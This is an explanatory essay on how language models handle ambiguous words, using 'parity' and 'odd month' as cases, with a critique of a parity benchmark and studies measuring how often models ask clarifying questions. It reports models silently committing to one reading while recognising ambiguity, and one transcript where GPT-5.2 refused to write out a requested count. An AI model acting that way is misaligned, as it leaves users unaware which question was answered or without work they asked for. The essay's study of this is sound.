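# Ambiguous words in prompts: how language models choose a meaning without saying so, with "parity" as the case

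## Ambiguous words, and what "parity" and "even" can mean

An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. People seldom notice such words in conversation, because the topic and setting make the intended meaning plain. These words matter more in exchanges with language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and it answers a user's prompt by generating a continuation piece by piece. The prompt may be a question, an instruction or a long document with a request at the end, and the reply depends on which meaning the model gives each word.

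The word "parity" has more than one meaning. Someone who asks for the parity of 100 may want to know whether one hundred is an even number, or may be reading 100 as three binary digits and want to know whether the count of 1s is even. The number one hundred is even, but the digits contain a single 1, so the count is odd. A model that replies only "even" has used the first meaning, and the user can't tell from the reply that there was a choice. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, write that language models often commit implicitly to one interpretation, which frustrates users and can create safety risks when the interpretation is wrong.

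### Senses, readings and what is not ambiguity

A sense is one established meaning of a word. "Bat" has one sense for the animal and another for the stick that hits a baseball. A reading is one way of understanding a whole prompt, with one sense chosen for each word. In "Draw the bat by the bank", "bat" and "bank" have two senses each, so the prompt has up to four readings, not all equally likely.

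The ambiguity of "parity" comes from the word itself, but grammar can also give a sentence two readings, even when none of its words has two relevant senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "The chicken is ready to eat", which can mean that the chicken is ready to eat something or that it is ready to be eaten.

*Polysemy and Philosophy* (Liu, 2025) defines polysemy as a word's having more than one sense. Many linguists use the term only for related senses, such as those of "in" in "in the car" and "in trouble". They treat "bat" the animal and "bat" the club as separate words that happen to look alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this line is hard to draw, and reports that many cognitive linguists see no principled way to draw it. The broad definition suits prompts better, because a wrong answer is equally unhelpful to the user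 whether or not the senses are related.

Vagueness is different from ambiguity. "Bald" has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and choosing between senses can't settle those cases. A request can also be underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something needed to fix the answer, though no word in it has two senses. The encyclopedia gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says "I am going to visit one of my sisters" without specifying which city. "What time does the sun set?" is underspecified if the user names no place. People call all of these "ambiguous" in everyday speech and in a fair amount of research on language models.

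Real requests mix underspecification, ambiguity and vagueness. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which evaluates how models handle ambiguous requests, uses an example whose meaning depends on "performance" and "seniority". The request doesn't specify how to measure performance, so somebody has to decide. "Seniority" is ambiguous, so somebody also has to decide whether it means age or rank. If it means age, the word is still vague, and somebody has to draw a line between senior and not senior.

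### When an ambiguity changes the answer

The same paper defines ambiguity formally. A(q) is the set of valid solutions consistent with a query q, and the query is ambiguous if |A(q)| > 1, meaning more than one solution fits. A set of user preferences P resolves the ambiguity when exactly one solution is consistent with both q and P. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) similarly calls a question "world ambiguous" if it has more than one correct answer. Answers that differ only in wording count as one, so "even" and "it is an even number" are a single answer.

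Both definitions cover more than ambiguous words. For example, "Name a prime number" has only one reading but infinitely many correct answers, and any of them will satisfy the person asking. A narrower notion is more useful for a word like "parity". An ambiguity is answer-changing if at least two plausible readings of the prompt give different correct answers.

Many ambiguities fail that test. In "Is 11000 an even number?" the digits may be decimal, which makes the number eleven thousand, or binary, which makes it twenty-four. The answer is yes either way, because a final 0 makes a number even in both notations. But the answer to "Is 11000 more than a thousand?" is yes in decimal and no in binary. The definition also requires readings to be plausible. The Even are a people of Siberia and the Russian Far East, with a language of the same name, but a question about even numbers needs no warning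 about them. How likely a reading must be to count as plausible is a judgement on which careful people can differ.

Silent resolution means answering under one reading of an ambiguous prompt without telling the user. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes it as "silently committing to one assumed interpretation". *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for conversational data analysis, gives an office example in which a user asks for an "efficiency ratio" and the model divides output by input, but the user had another formula in mind. The mismatch is hard to spot because the figure looks fine and is correct under some definition.

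Silent resolution can still produce a correct answer. If the user who asked about 100 meant the number, the reply "even" is correct, although it doesn't mention the other reading. The term also doesn't imply that the model could reach the other reading and left it out. *What Is a Clarification?* distinguishes the correct answers that exist from those a particular model can reach, which may differ between models given the same question. A model that can reach only one answer has no second reading to mention, but the user can't tell its reply from that of a model that left one out.

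A model can instead flag the ambiguity, which means telling the user that the prompt has more than one reading, or which reading the answer assumes. "As a number, 100 is even" is a light flag that names only the assumed reading. "Even as a number, odd if you mean the count of 1s" is a fuller flag that answers both readings. The model can go further with a clarifying question, asking which reading the user meant before answering. Many current models also generate reasoning tokens, text that works through a problem before the final answer. If a model mentions the two meanings only in that text, the remark isn't a flag for a user who sees only the answer.

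The person writing a prompt can reword an ambiguous question in two ways. A paraphrase keeps every reading open, as when "What is the parity of 100?" becomes "Tell me the parity of 100." A disambiguating rewording, such as "Is the number of 1s in the string 100 even or odd?", leaves only one reading.

### The senses of "parity"

In arithmetic, a whole number's parity is whether it is even or odd. A number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k, and odd if it equals 2k + 1. The last digit determines parity in both decimal and binary.

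Computer scientists more often speak of the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of 1s in it is even or odd. The parity function returns 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number, which is the remainder when the sum of the bits is divided by 2. In symbols, f(x₁, …, xₙ) = x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ … ⊕ xₙ, where ⊕ is "exclusive or", an operation that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Flipping any one bit changes the result, whereas the parity of a number written in binary depends only on its last bit.

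Engineers use the same count to detect errors. A sender adds one extra bit, the parity bit, to a piece of data, and the receiver counts the 1s again. Under even parity, the sender chooses the extra bit so that the total number of 1s, including that bit, is even. Under odd parity, the total must be odd. The data 1001 has two 1s, so it is sent as 10010 under even parity and as 10011 under odd parity. The check detects one flipped bit but misses two, because the second flip cancels the first one's effect on the count's parity. If the total length is even, odd parity also detects a faulty line that delivers only 0s or only 1s.

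The even-parity bit always equals the value of the parity function, and the odd-parity bit is always its opposite. The phrase "even parity" can describe data that contains an even number of 1s, or it can name the convention that a device follows. For example, the data 100 has odd parity, but a device set to even parity carries it as 1001.

The parity flag is a single bit inside a processor that records the parity of the last result. In x86 processors, which most desktop computers use, the flag is 1 when the number of 1s is even, the reverse of the parity function. After a result of 26, which is 11010 in binary and has three 1s, the flag is 0. After a result of 10, which is 1010 and has two 1s, it is 1. The flag covers only the lowest eight bits, so the two can agree for larger numbers. In binary, 256 is a 1 followed by eight 0s. Its lowest eight bits contain no 1s, so the flag is 1, and all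 nine bits together contain a single 1, so the parity function is also 1.

Specialists get this wrong too. Raymond Chen (2026), in *Just shows that nobody cares about debugging the parity flag any more*, reported that the Windows debugging engine for 64-bit x86 processors had swapped the parity flag's labels, showing "po" (parity odd) for "pe" (parity even) and vice versa. He said the bug had gone unreported for over two decades. One reader replied that setting the flag for even parity "has always felt backwards".

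Mathematicians also use parity to describe a permutation, which is a rearrangement of objects. A permutation is even if an even number of swaps produces it, and odd if an odd number does. Turning ABC into BCA takes two swaps (A with B, then A with C), so that permutation is even. No permutation can be both. In physics, parity describes how a quantity or process behaves under a kind of mirror symmetry in which all three directions of space reverse. A quantity has even parity if it stays the same and odd parity if it changes sign.

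In obstetrics, a woman's parity is roughly the number of times she has given birth. *The Association between Grand Multiparity and Adverse Neonatal Outcomes*, a cohort study from Ha'il in Saudi Arabia, gives the generally accepted definition as the number of pregnancies in which she gave birth at twenty weeks or later, whether or not the child was alive, with twins counted once. It adds that clinicians have not reached a consensus. *Parity and the risks of adverse birth outcomes*, a study of Chinese mothers, defines parity as the number of children ever born to a woman. A mother whose only pregnancy produced twins therefore has a parity of 1 by the Ha'il definition and 2 by the Chinese one. According to *Relationship between parity and the problems that appear in the postpartum period*, professionals who care for mothers and newborns do not all understand the term the same way, so someone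 who picks the obstetric sense still has to choose a definition.

Outside the sciences, "parity" mostly means equality. Pay parity is equal pay. Purchasing power parity is the exchange rate at which two currencies would buy the same amount. Nuclear parity is a balance of strategic weapons between two powers, and a sports league has parity when its teams are about equally good. In Britain, "parity of esteem" is the principle that mental health deserves the same weight as physical health.

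### Two strings worked through

The senses that deal with numbers and bits are the most likely to fit the same prompt. The table shows the result each gives for two short strings.

| What "parity" refers to | 11000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the number is even or odd | even | even |
| Whether the count of 1s is even or odd | even (two 1s) | odd (one 1) |
| Value of the parity function | 0 | 1 |
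| Parity bit under even parity | 0 | 1 |
| Parity bit under odd parity | 1 | 0 |
| x86 parity flag | 1 | 0 |

For 11000, the two most common readings both give the answer "even", because the number is even and so is its count of 1s. If the user wants a digit, the answer is still ambiguous, because the parity function gives 0 while the odd-parity bit and the processor flag are both 1. For 100, the answer in words is ambiguous too, because the number is even but its count of 1s is odd.

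The parity of a binary number is its last bit, and the parity of its count of 1s is the exclusive or of all its bits. The two agree exactly when the bits before the last one contain an even number of 1s. They agree for 11000, where those bits are 1100, with two 1s, but not for 100, where they are 10, with one. Among all strings of a given length of at least two bits, exactly half meet the condition. So if someone picks a five-bit string at random and asks whether its parity is even or odd, there is a one in two chance that the answer depends on which sense is meant. This matters for any test that uses the word in a prompt. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) uses the parity of binary strings as one of its problems for defining how far a model gets before its first error.

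### "Even", "odd" and the odd month

"Even" and "odd" have most of the mathematical senses of "parity" and some others. Numbers, counts of bits and permutations can be even or odd, and so can functions. A function f is even if f(−x) = f(x) for every x, and odd if f(−x) = −f(x) for every x. For functions, the two words aren't opposites, because most functions are neither even nor odd, and the function that is 0 everywhere is both.

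In ordinary English, an even floor is level, an even split gives everyone the same share, and an even temper is steady. "Odd" can mean peculiar, or left without a partner, as with an odd sock. These everyday senses can be confused with the arithmetical ones. If a request says to "divide the 15 sweets into even piles", three piles of five are even in the sense of equal, though five is an odd number. Similarly, "the odd houses on this street" can mean the odd-numbered houses, which in some countries are all on one side, or the houses that look peculiar.

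The question "Was this person born in an odd month?" allows at least three readings. "Odd" may describe the month's number in the calendar or its number of days, or it may mean that the month is peculiar. February, which has 28 days, or 29 in leap years, is the natural candidate for a peculiar month.

| What makes a month odd | August | February |
|---|---|---|
| An odd place in the calendar | no (month 8) | no (month 2) |
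| An odd number of days | yes (31) | no (28), but yes in a leap year (29) |
| Being irregular | no | yes |

Most people would assume the calendar reading. A model may use either of the other two, although they look contrived. *Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports both in explanations collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.

The two readings give the same answer from January to July, when odd-numbered months have 31 days and even-numbered months have 30, or 28 in February's case. From August to December, they give opposite answers every month. Someone who tried the question only on a few people with spring birthdays would not notice the ambiguity.

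### How context settles the sense, and why languages allow ambiguity

These ambiguities rarely confuse people, because the surrounding words usually leave only one plausible meaning. "The patient's parity is 2" is about births, "seven data bits and even parity" is about a serial connection, and "parity between nurses and doctors" is about pay or standing. Grammar alone can also settle the meaning. In "I want to see you duck", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the sentence structure rules out the bird. The setting can supply information that the words leave out. People who order filet mignon don't need to say whether they want it cooked, because being at a restaurant or a butcher's counter makes that clear.

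Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient system of communication will be ambiguous, as long as context carries information about meaning. They disagree with theorists such as the linguist Noam Chomsky, who cited ambiguity as a sign that language is not well designed for communication.

Their first argument comes from information theory. Let M be the set of meanings a speaker might intend, and P(m) the probability of each meaning m. The listener's uncertainty is the entropy H[M] = −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m), measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. If the listener knows the context C, the average remaining uncertainty is H[M|C], which is smaller than H[M] if context is informative at all.

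To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that "parity" on its own had four equally likely senses, giving 2 bits of uncertainty. On a maternity chart, the sense to do with births might have a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, which reduces the uncertainty to about 0.24 bits. A longer term that removed all 2 bits by itself would mostly repeat what the chart had already made clear. An efficient language leaves out that repetition, so its words look ambiguous outside their usual context.

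The second argument is that ambiguity saves effort. Some words are easier to say and process than others because they are short or common. Suppose two meanings rarely appear in the same context, such as a run in baseball and a run in a pair of tights. If each had its own word, one word would be harder than the other. If both share the easier word, the first meaning takes no more effort to express and the second takes less. The NATO alphabet instead adds effort to prevent confusion. Pilots say "Bravo", which takes longer than "B", because "B" is too easy to mishear over a noisy radio line.

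If this is right, easy words should have more meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues checked dictionary data for English, German and Dutch, and found that shorter and more frequent word forms had more meanings in all three. In their English data, 3,175 verbs had 10,358 senses, more than three each on average, and 20,582 nouns averaged two.

Later studies disagree about how to interpret such patterns, at least for homophones, words that sound the same. In an earlier study, Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen argued that easy forms have more homophones simply because they consist of common sound sequences. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *On Homophony and Rényi Entropy*, corrected a flaw in that study's method and found no clear pressure for or against homophony. Trott and Bergen (2022), in *Languages are efficient, but for whom?*, then calculated how many homophones each word in six languages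 should have, given its sounds and length, and found that frequent words had fewer than expected. They take this as a sign that languages spare listeners some disambiguation, since a pressure only to make speaking easier would have given the most common words even more meanings.

The dispute is about the forces that shaped vocabularies, so it doesn't affect the entropy argument, which depends on the context being informative. Piantadosi and colleagues also explicitly assume that speaker and listener have similar expectations about language and the world, and the same ability to use the context.

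"Parity" does not reliably meet either condition. Its senses in obstetrics and in currency markets are clearly distinct, as the two runs are. But the parity of a number, the parity of its count of 1s, the parity bit and the processor flag all belong to computing, and one lesson on binary arithmetic might use several of them, so knowing that a prompt is about computing does little to separate them. Short prompts also tend to lack context. Someone who types "What is the parity of 100?" may have a lecture slide or a page of code open, but unless the prompt includes some of it, the model has only six words to work from.

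## What tests with "parity" in the prompt can show

Parity problems are popular tests of language models because a short program can generate thousands of them and check every answer. But a model that gives an unexpected answer may have miscounted, or it may have correctly answered a question the researcher didn't mean to ask. In January 2026, Sato reported in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, could not compute the parity of 11000. A counting mistake seems odd with only five digits, so it is natural to suspect that the model took "parity" in a different sense.

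### The zero-error horizon

Sato's zero-error horizon is the largest size n for which a model correctly answers every problem of size n or smaller. To find it, a tester gives the model every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on until the model gets one wrong. Sato calls that problem a limiter.

For parity, the size is the number of bits. GPT-5.2 was right on every string of one to four bits, but at five bits it answered 1 for 11000. The expected answer was 0 because the string has two 1s. Its horizon for parity was therefore 4.

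There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 strings of n bits or fewer, or 30 for n = 4, 2,046 for n = 10 and more than two million for n = 20. This growth makes the horizon a strict measure. A model that is right 99% of the time at every length, with errors at random, has a 74% chance of answering correctly on all 30 strings of up to four bits (0.99³⁰), but only a 28% chance on all 126 strings of up to six bits. So a horizon of 4 means the model failed on at least one five-bit string, but it may have been right on nearly all the others.

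Sato wants a strict measure. A horizon gives users a range with no errors and a specific failure that anyone can check, while an average score doesn't show where errors begin. Sato argues that anyone planning to use language models in safety-critical settings should learn from their mistakes on such simple problems.

### Did the model misread the word?

The paper's abstract describes the task as computing "the parity of a short string like 11000", so it is unclear from the abstract whether the prompt defined the term. A definition would make a misreading unlikely, so the fairest way to test the idea is to assume that the model saw the word without one. Sato varied the wording of a multiplication prompt on Alibaba's Qwen models, but multiplication doesn't have competing meanings as "parity" does.

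The wrong answer fits two other senses of "parity", the odd-parity bit and the x86 parity flag. GPT-4's explanations about odd months show that a model can adopt an unlikely sense, so the model could have done so here. The 30 shorter strings are the best evidence that it didn't. For each sense, the table shows the score of a model that used it throughout.

| Reading | Answer for 11000 | Score on the 30 shorter strings | First error |
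|---|---|---|---|
| Parity function | 0 | 30 | none |
| Whether the number is odd (1) or even (0) | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| Odd-parity bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x86 parity flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| What GPT-5.2 did | 1 | 30 | 11000 |

No fixed reading of "parity" matches GPT-5.2's answers. A model that used the odd-parity bit or the processor flag would have failed on the first string, a single 0. A model that judged the number would have failed on 10, which is an even number with an odd count of 1s, but would have been right about 11000. Luck is not a plausible explanation either, since random guesses of 0 or 1 would get all 30 strings right about once in a billion attempts.

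The reading could still have shifted from one string to the next. If GPT-5.2 switched to the odd-parity sense at random on 5% of strings, it would have had a 21% chance of answering all of the first 30 correctly, so the data don't exclude such a switch. But a model that miscounted 5% of the time would have had the same chance, and miscounting requires fewer assumptions. The most obvious reason for a shift would be that 11000 looks like eleven thousand, a round decimal number, but that reading would have led the model to the right answer, "even".

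Two other failures by GPT-5.2 suggest that it counts unreliably. Sato found that it could not tell whether a short string of brackets was balanced, a task that does not involve the word "parity". *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) includes transcripts of GPT-5.2 deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s in a list of 25 bits. In one, the model wrote that it had counted thirteen 1s and concluded that they were the majority. The answer was wrong, so the list had at most twelve 1s. GPT-5.2 did not always count one bit at a time when the prompt told it to, and in one transcript it refused to write out the count.

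### Other tests called "parity"

Researchers use the label "parity" for several tasks. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, gave models a string of bits separated by spaces and asked for its parity. Their prompt defines this as the parity function, then asks the model to "report that parity bit". Without the definition, that phrase could also mean the odd-parity bit.

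The prompt also includes three solved examples, and the one the researchers print shows why examples can't replace a definition. Its string, 110001001111, has seven 1s and ends in 1, so the answer is 1 whether "parity" refers to the count of 1s or to the binary number itself. The test string printed after it, 10111010, has five 1s but ends in 0, so the two readings give different answers.

*Why Prompt Design Matters and Works* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls its task "Parity Check", but the word "parity" doesn't appear in the prompt. The model sees a list of letters and must reply True if a given letter occurs an even number of times. In a task labelled "Parity" in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), the model must say whether the number of 2s in a sequence of digits is even or odd. The example has 41 digits, 18 of them 2s, so the answer is "even", although the sequence is an odd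 number when read as a whole.

| Test | What the model counts | Reply for an even count | Is "parity" in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altabaa and colleagues | 1s in a string of bits | 0 | yes, with a definition |
| Zhang and colleagues | one letter in a list | True | no |
| *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* | 2s in a sequence of digits | even | no |

Programmers usually store True as 1, so the code that Zhang and colleagues chose is the reverse of the parity function. Anyone who merged the two datasets without noticing this would mark every correct answer in one of them as wrong. The scores aren't directly comparable either. Altabaa and colleagues adjust for guessing with the formula (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the accuracy and b is the score of the best constant answer, which is one half for parity. They count a task as solved at an adjusted score of 90%, which for parity means 95% of answers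 are correct. Zhang and colleagues report an accuracy of 94% for one of their prompts, which would be just below that threshold.

All three prompts make the meaning of "parity" clear, so they show how models do on parity when misreading is unlikely. Altabaa and colleagues tested five models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None reached the threshold at 128 bits, the longest length tested. Those strings are far longer than the five-bit string 11000, so the result doesn't directly explain Sato's case, but it shows that models can fail at parity even when the prompt defines it.

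Altabaa and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch. Transformers are the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The training data contained only bits and the correct answers, so there were no words to misread. Eight bits can form only 256 different strings, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 256 times. Even so, the trained networks were right on only 50% to 59% of their training examples, little better than guessing.

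Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the cause is what Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin call sensitivity. The average sensitivity of a function f on strings of n bits is the expected number of bits that would change the answer if flipped:

as(f) = E[ |{i : f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)}| ]

The parity function has an average sensitivity of n, the highest possible, compared with only 1 for "is this binary number even?" According to Hahn and Rofin, when a function is as sensitive to its input as parity is, the network that computes it is just as sensitive to its internal settings. A slight change to those settings spoils the answers, so training, which works by slight changes, rarely finds settings that work.

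So the most common rival reading of "parity" is also far easier to compute. A model that judged whether the number was odd or even would probably make few mistakes under that reading, and the answers marked wrong would be almost exactly those for strings where the two readings disagree. But findings from small networks only partly apply to large ones. Altabaa and colleagues' small networks learned to decide whether at least half the bits were 1s, but the large language models, with reasoning off, failed at that task on long strings.

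### The objection about reasoning tokens

One objection is that GPT-5.2 answered without any reasoning tokens, and a model shouldn't be expected to count reliably that way. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token it generates, however long the input is. Zhang and colleagues explain that written intermediate steps get around this limit, because the model can reread a running count and add to it.

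In their experiments, GPT-4o answered the same parity question under four different prompts, with 50 lists for each. When the prompt prohibited intermediate steps, the model was right 58% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with so few lists. "Think step by step" raised accuracy to 94%, and instructions to write down a running count raised it to 100%. The fourth prompt told the model to write "yes" or "no" for each letter and decide at the end, and accuracy fell to 42%. That method is logically sound, but the model still has to count the yeses before it can answer.

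Zhang and colleagues found the same order in a larger experiment on GPT-4o mini, with 1,000 lists in each cell.

| Letters in the list | No instructions on method | "Think step by step" | Running count | Yes or no for each letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.9% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 49.9% |
| 35 | 53.3% | 64.7% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

GPT-5 with reasoning on solved most of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks up to 128 bits, and they do not list parity among the exceptions. The title of Sato's paper is therefore too broad. GPT-5.2 failed to count to five under one set of conditions, and its horizon could be much longer under others.

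The reason to test models without aids is that people use them that way. Switching reasoning off saves time and money, and a count is often a small step in a larger job, so a user wouldn't think to ask for a written tally. Sato treats a short horizon as a danger signal, which is fair for such a user because a wrong 1 looks the same as a right one. The model still made an error on 11000, though the objection limits how far that result extends.

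If a prompt uses "parity" without defining it and accuracy rises when reasoning is on, it is hard to tell why. A model that writes "there are two 1s, so the parity is even" has counted step by step, but it has also settled on one meaning of the word, and either change could explain the rise. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem because their prompt never uses the word, so their gains must come mainly from better counting.

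### How to separate misreading from miscounting

A test can separate the two explanations only if it uses strings on which the readings of "parity" give different answers. Four five-bit strings are enough to show the pattern.

| String | Parity function | Number odd (1) or even (0) | Odd-parity bit or x86 flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

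Someone who tested only 11000 and 11001 could not tell a model that counts the 1s from one that looks at the last digit. With all four strings, each column has its own pattern. A model that occasionally miscounts would mostly follow the parity function, with errors that don't match either of the other columns.

The tester would then put the same strings into two prompts. One would ask only "What is the parity of 11000?" The other would add a definition, such as "that is, whether the number of 1s in it is even or odd". The definition should remove most of the errors if the model misread the word, but leave the error rate about the same if it miscounted. A third prompt could leave out the word "parity", in case it suggests another sense even next to a definition.

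A test would need to run each prompt in two forms, one that allows only a one-word answer and one that lets the model write freely. Free answers often reveal which sense the model chose, but they also improve its counting, so the prompt with the bare word and the prompt with the definition have to be compared in the same form. A gap between the two prompts when only one-word answers are allowed would suggest that the word is causing the errors. If one-word answers are still much worse than free ones when the prompt includes the definition, the likely cause is the counting.

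Asking for 0 or 1 could spoil the result by adding a second ambiguity, because the model may know that the count is even and still use the processor's code, in which even is 1. Running the test once with digits and once with the words "even" and "odd" would show whether the code caused a wrong answer. Spacing could affect the result too, because 1 1 0 0 0 looks like a list, which favours the counting sense, while an unbroken 11000 looks like a number. Spaces also make counting easier, because language models receive text in chunks that can merge neighbouring characters. Zhang and colleagues put their letters in a list with quotation marks and commas for this reason. A tester who changed the spacing and the wording together would not know which change had helped.

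Asking separately how many 1s each string contains would also help. An answer of 0 or 1 hides the size of a mistake, since a model that counted three 1s in 11000 and one that counted five would both reply 1. The size of a mistake can hint at how a model calculates. In Sato's work on multiplication, 58% of the smallest Qwen2.5 model's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, compared with 90% of the largest model's. Sato takes this as a sign that larger models follow something like long multiplication and make mistakes in single steps. If a model miscounted the 1s in the same strings whose parity it got wrong, there would be little reason to think the word "parity" caused the errors.

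The experiment would need only 1,152 short requests. To detect a drop in the error rate from 5% to 1% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a tester needs about 280 answers per condition. The 32 strings of five bits and the 256 strings of eight bits would supply 288, and two prompts with two answer forms make four conditions.

None of the studies described here has run this comparison in full. Altabaa and colleagues define "parity" in their prompt and don't test the word without a definition, while Zhang and colleagues and *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* leave the word out. Their results show that models can fail at parity without misreading anything, so a counting error is the more likely explanation for 11000. None of the studies measures how often "parity" without a definition leads a model to choose another meaning.

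## How often models notice an ambiguity, and how often they say so

When a model answers under one reading of "parity", the reply alone doesn't show whether the model missed the other reading or recognised it and left it out. Researchers can find out only by testing recognition and reporting separately. To test recognition, they ask the model whether a question is ambiguous. To test reporting, they ask the question itself and check whether the reply mentions the ambiguity. Few of these tests use words like "parity", and most use questions with an unclear name or date, or with a detail missing.

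### The same questions, judged and answered

Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie ran both tests on the same questions for *Knowing but Not Showing*, published in May 2026. They took 1,000 questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 unambiguous, from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions for which annotators had worked out the possible readings. The collection also contains 2,460 rewrites that make the ambiguous questions more specific, about four for each.

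In one test, Su and Cardie had ten models answer the questions directly. In the other, they gave the models a definition of ambiguity and had them label each question ambiguous or unambiguous. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, recorded whether each reply in the first test contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran both tests with the question alone, and again with passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

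Without passages, the models answered on average 54% of the unambiguous questions and 46% of the ambiguous ones correctly. Passages raised these figures to 67% and 55%. The table compares the models' judgements with their behaviour, in percentages. The judgements were made without passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Unambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clarifying questions on ambiguous questions, no passages | The same, with passages |
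|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

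On average, the models called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but they answered only 1.2% of them with a clarifying question, roughly 70 times in 5,750 replies. Refusals were about as rare, and no model refused more than 1.7% of the ambiguous questions.

The 62% overstates how well the models recognise ambiguity, because they also called 49% of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B called questions ambiguous almost equally often in both groups, while GPT-4 called nearly everything unambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 separated the groups best, with a difference of 24 percentage points. Some of the false alarms are defensible, because the prompt's definition of ambiguity includes any question that lacks the context needed to settle its meaning. AmbigQA treats a question as unambiguous if the passages leave one reading, which a model can't check without the passages.

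The models had a modest ability to recognise ambiguity but rarely asked clarifying questions, and the few they asked were poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most often, did so for 5.4% of unambiguous questions and 4.9% of ambiguous ones.

With passages, the models asked for clarification on only 0.4% of the ambiguous questions, and no model asked more often than it had without them. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat a passage as a sign that the question has an answer. Yet the passages made the models better overall at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. The share of ambiguous questions they recognised fell from 62% to 59%, but the share of clear questions they wrongly called ambiguous fell further, from 49% to 38%. Assistants that search the web before replying also work from passages, the condition in which the models asked the fewest clarifying questions.

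Models may fail to mention some ambiguities because they can't answer the question correctly under every reading. GPT-4.1 answered at least one specific rewrite correctly for 64% of the ambiguous questions, but every rewrite correctly for only 21%. A model can still mention a reading without being able to answer the question under it, but that is less useful to the user.

The 1.2% measures only how often models asked for clarification, and they could have flagged ambiguities more often than that. The categories GPT-5 nano used to classify replies did not include one for replies that state an assumption or answer several readings. Su and Cardie give the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. A reply that named all three actresses with their dates would count as an ordinary answer, even though it makes the ambiguity clear to the user.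 The instruction to answer directly may also have discouraged models from asking about ambiguities or flagging them.

GPT-5 nano's labels are also sometimes inconsistent with one another. It recorded an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals. It should therefore have labelled at least 99.2% as an answer and nothing else, but it gave that label to only 91.7%. The mismatch is nearly as large for unambiguous questions, so it probably comes from labelling errors rather than from replies that flagged an ambiguity in ways the other categories missed.

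All ten models are now old. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are more recent, although newer models have replaced them too. A program played a user who had one reading in mind and corrected the model whenever its answer assumed another. The prompt gave no hint that the question was ambiguous, and the models mostly answered right away. On AmbigQA questions, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 made 0.88. About 32% of GPT-5.4's conversations and 31% of Claude's contained no wrong assumption and no needless question.

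These figures are no better than guessing would produce. The test repeated each of its 1,142 questions once for every possible reading, which made 3,649 conversations. A model that picked one reading of each question and always answered it correctly would match the user in 31% of all conversations, 42% of those about database queries and 33% of those about charts. The two models had clean conversations in 36% to 38% of the database cases and 19% to 20% of the chart cases. However, the program corrected wrong guesses whether or not the model had said it was guessing, so the test can't show how often the models guessed without saying so.

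### What the 32% for GPT-4 measured

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces AmbiEnt, a test built from 1,645 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether one sentence makes the other true, makes it false or leaves it open. A pair is ambiguous if different readings lead to different verdicts. For example, "John and Anna are married" makes "John and Anna are not a couple" false if they are married to each other, but leaves it open if each may have a different spouse. About 35% of the pairs are ambiguous. The paper's 32% result for GPT-4 is not the rate at which the model recognized ambiguity.

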